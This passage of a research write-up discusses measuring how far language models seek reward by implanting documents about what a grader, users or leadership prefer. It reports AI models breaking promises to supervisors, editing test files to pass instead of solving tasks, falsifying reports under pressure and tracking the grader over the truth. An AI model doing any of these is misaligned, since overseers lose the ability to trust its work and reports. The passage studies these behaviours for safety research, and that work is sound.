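The documents need to give the parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, they described one party's preference at a time, and models inferred that the other parties shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership must want them too. The team also avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because models may disbelieve the statement or treat it as a test. GPT-5.5 treated such a prompt as a test and wrote the code that users preferred.

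To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model with publicly available weights: one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified the party each version was trained to please every time. For instance, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points over the users for comprehensions.

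Results were weaker on three other sets of coding tasks, where the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, though less than the original model did. The team attributes this to the test model, gpt-oss-120b, which already favoured the grader before this training and learned the user-pleasing role least well. The check was only partly successful, and the team adds that such brief training may instil surface habits instead of deep preferences.

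### The grader gap during training

The main test used four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's advantage over every other party rose from the earliest checkpoint to the latest. The gaps among the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to any document they read. The rise was clear on the short Python tasks but small or uncertain on some others.

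The team then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the agent has to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool that it needs to complete its assignment. The documents said either that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The figures show how often the agent broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
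|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. It mostly kept its promise only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the leadership wanted the task completed in that case. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the agent was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

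Training that rewards cheating also widened the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b on coding tasks with automatic tests, and the model learned to edit the test files instead of solving the tasks. Its average grader gap over the three other parties was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15. These figures come from one style, comprehensions, on the short Python tasks, though most of the other comparisons also showed a wider gap after this training. The documents never mentioned editing test files, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than that trick.

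Each figure comes from a single round of training on the documents. When the team repeated one setting five times with an earlier version of the method, the final rates differed by 4 points. The five document sets overlapped heavily, so that spread probably understates the noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a rise of 53 points.

The growth over time is less certain to generalize, because it was measured in one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking or that it failed to apply what it read. The team didn't check broadly whether the documents changed the models in other ways. Future models may notice implanted beliefs, which would undermine the measurement.

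Højmark and colleagues suggest that a sudden rise in the gap could warn developers that a grader is rewarding something unintended. But measuring the gap doesn't remove the proxy. If developers penalize the bad behaviour it exposes, a reward-seeker may just update its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

### Training that is not indifferent

Theorem 5.2 shows only that training may return an evaluation simulator. It assumes indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, the training algorithm could return either agent. Real training has inductive biases, tendencies to find some solutions more readily than others. If the truth about code is easier to learn than an engineer's blind spots, these biases may favour honesty. They could also favour reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues expect with further reinforcement learning, because tracking the grader earns high reward across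 many tasks.

Students that outperform their teachers offer some support for a helpful bias. Such a student must have avoided copying some of its teacher's errors, even though copying them would have fitted the labels more closely. But *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that these students still lag behind models trained on true labels, and that wrong labels given with high confidence do far more harm when the data later shift. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the student's lead over the biased teacher also depended on how many minority images the teacher had labelled.

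Developers could also try to distinguish the two goals by examining the model's internals. The impossibility result covers only training whose feedback depends on behaviour. If a developer could read what an agent represents as true and reward answers that match it, an evaluation simulator would no longer receive the maximum reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* leaves this to future work and cautions that AI systems may not have interpretable beliefs.

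Early evidence suggests that some of the relevant representations can be found. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation affects behaviour, but not that training against it would produce an honest model. Any tool used to read the model's beliefs would also become part of the evaluator, so if it made predictable mistakes, training could favour agents whose beliefs it misreads.
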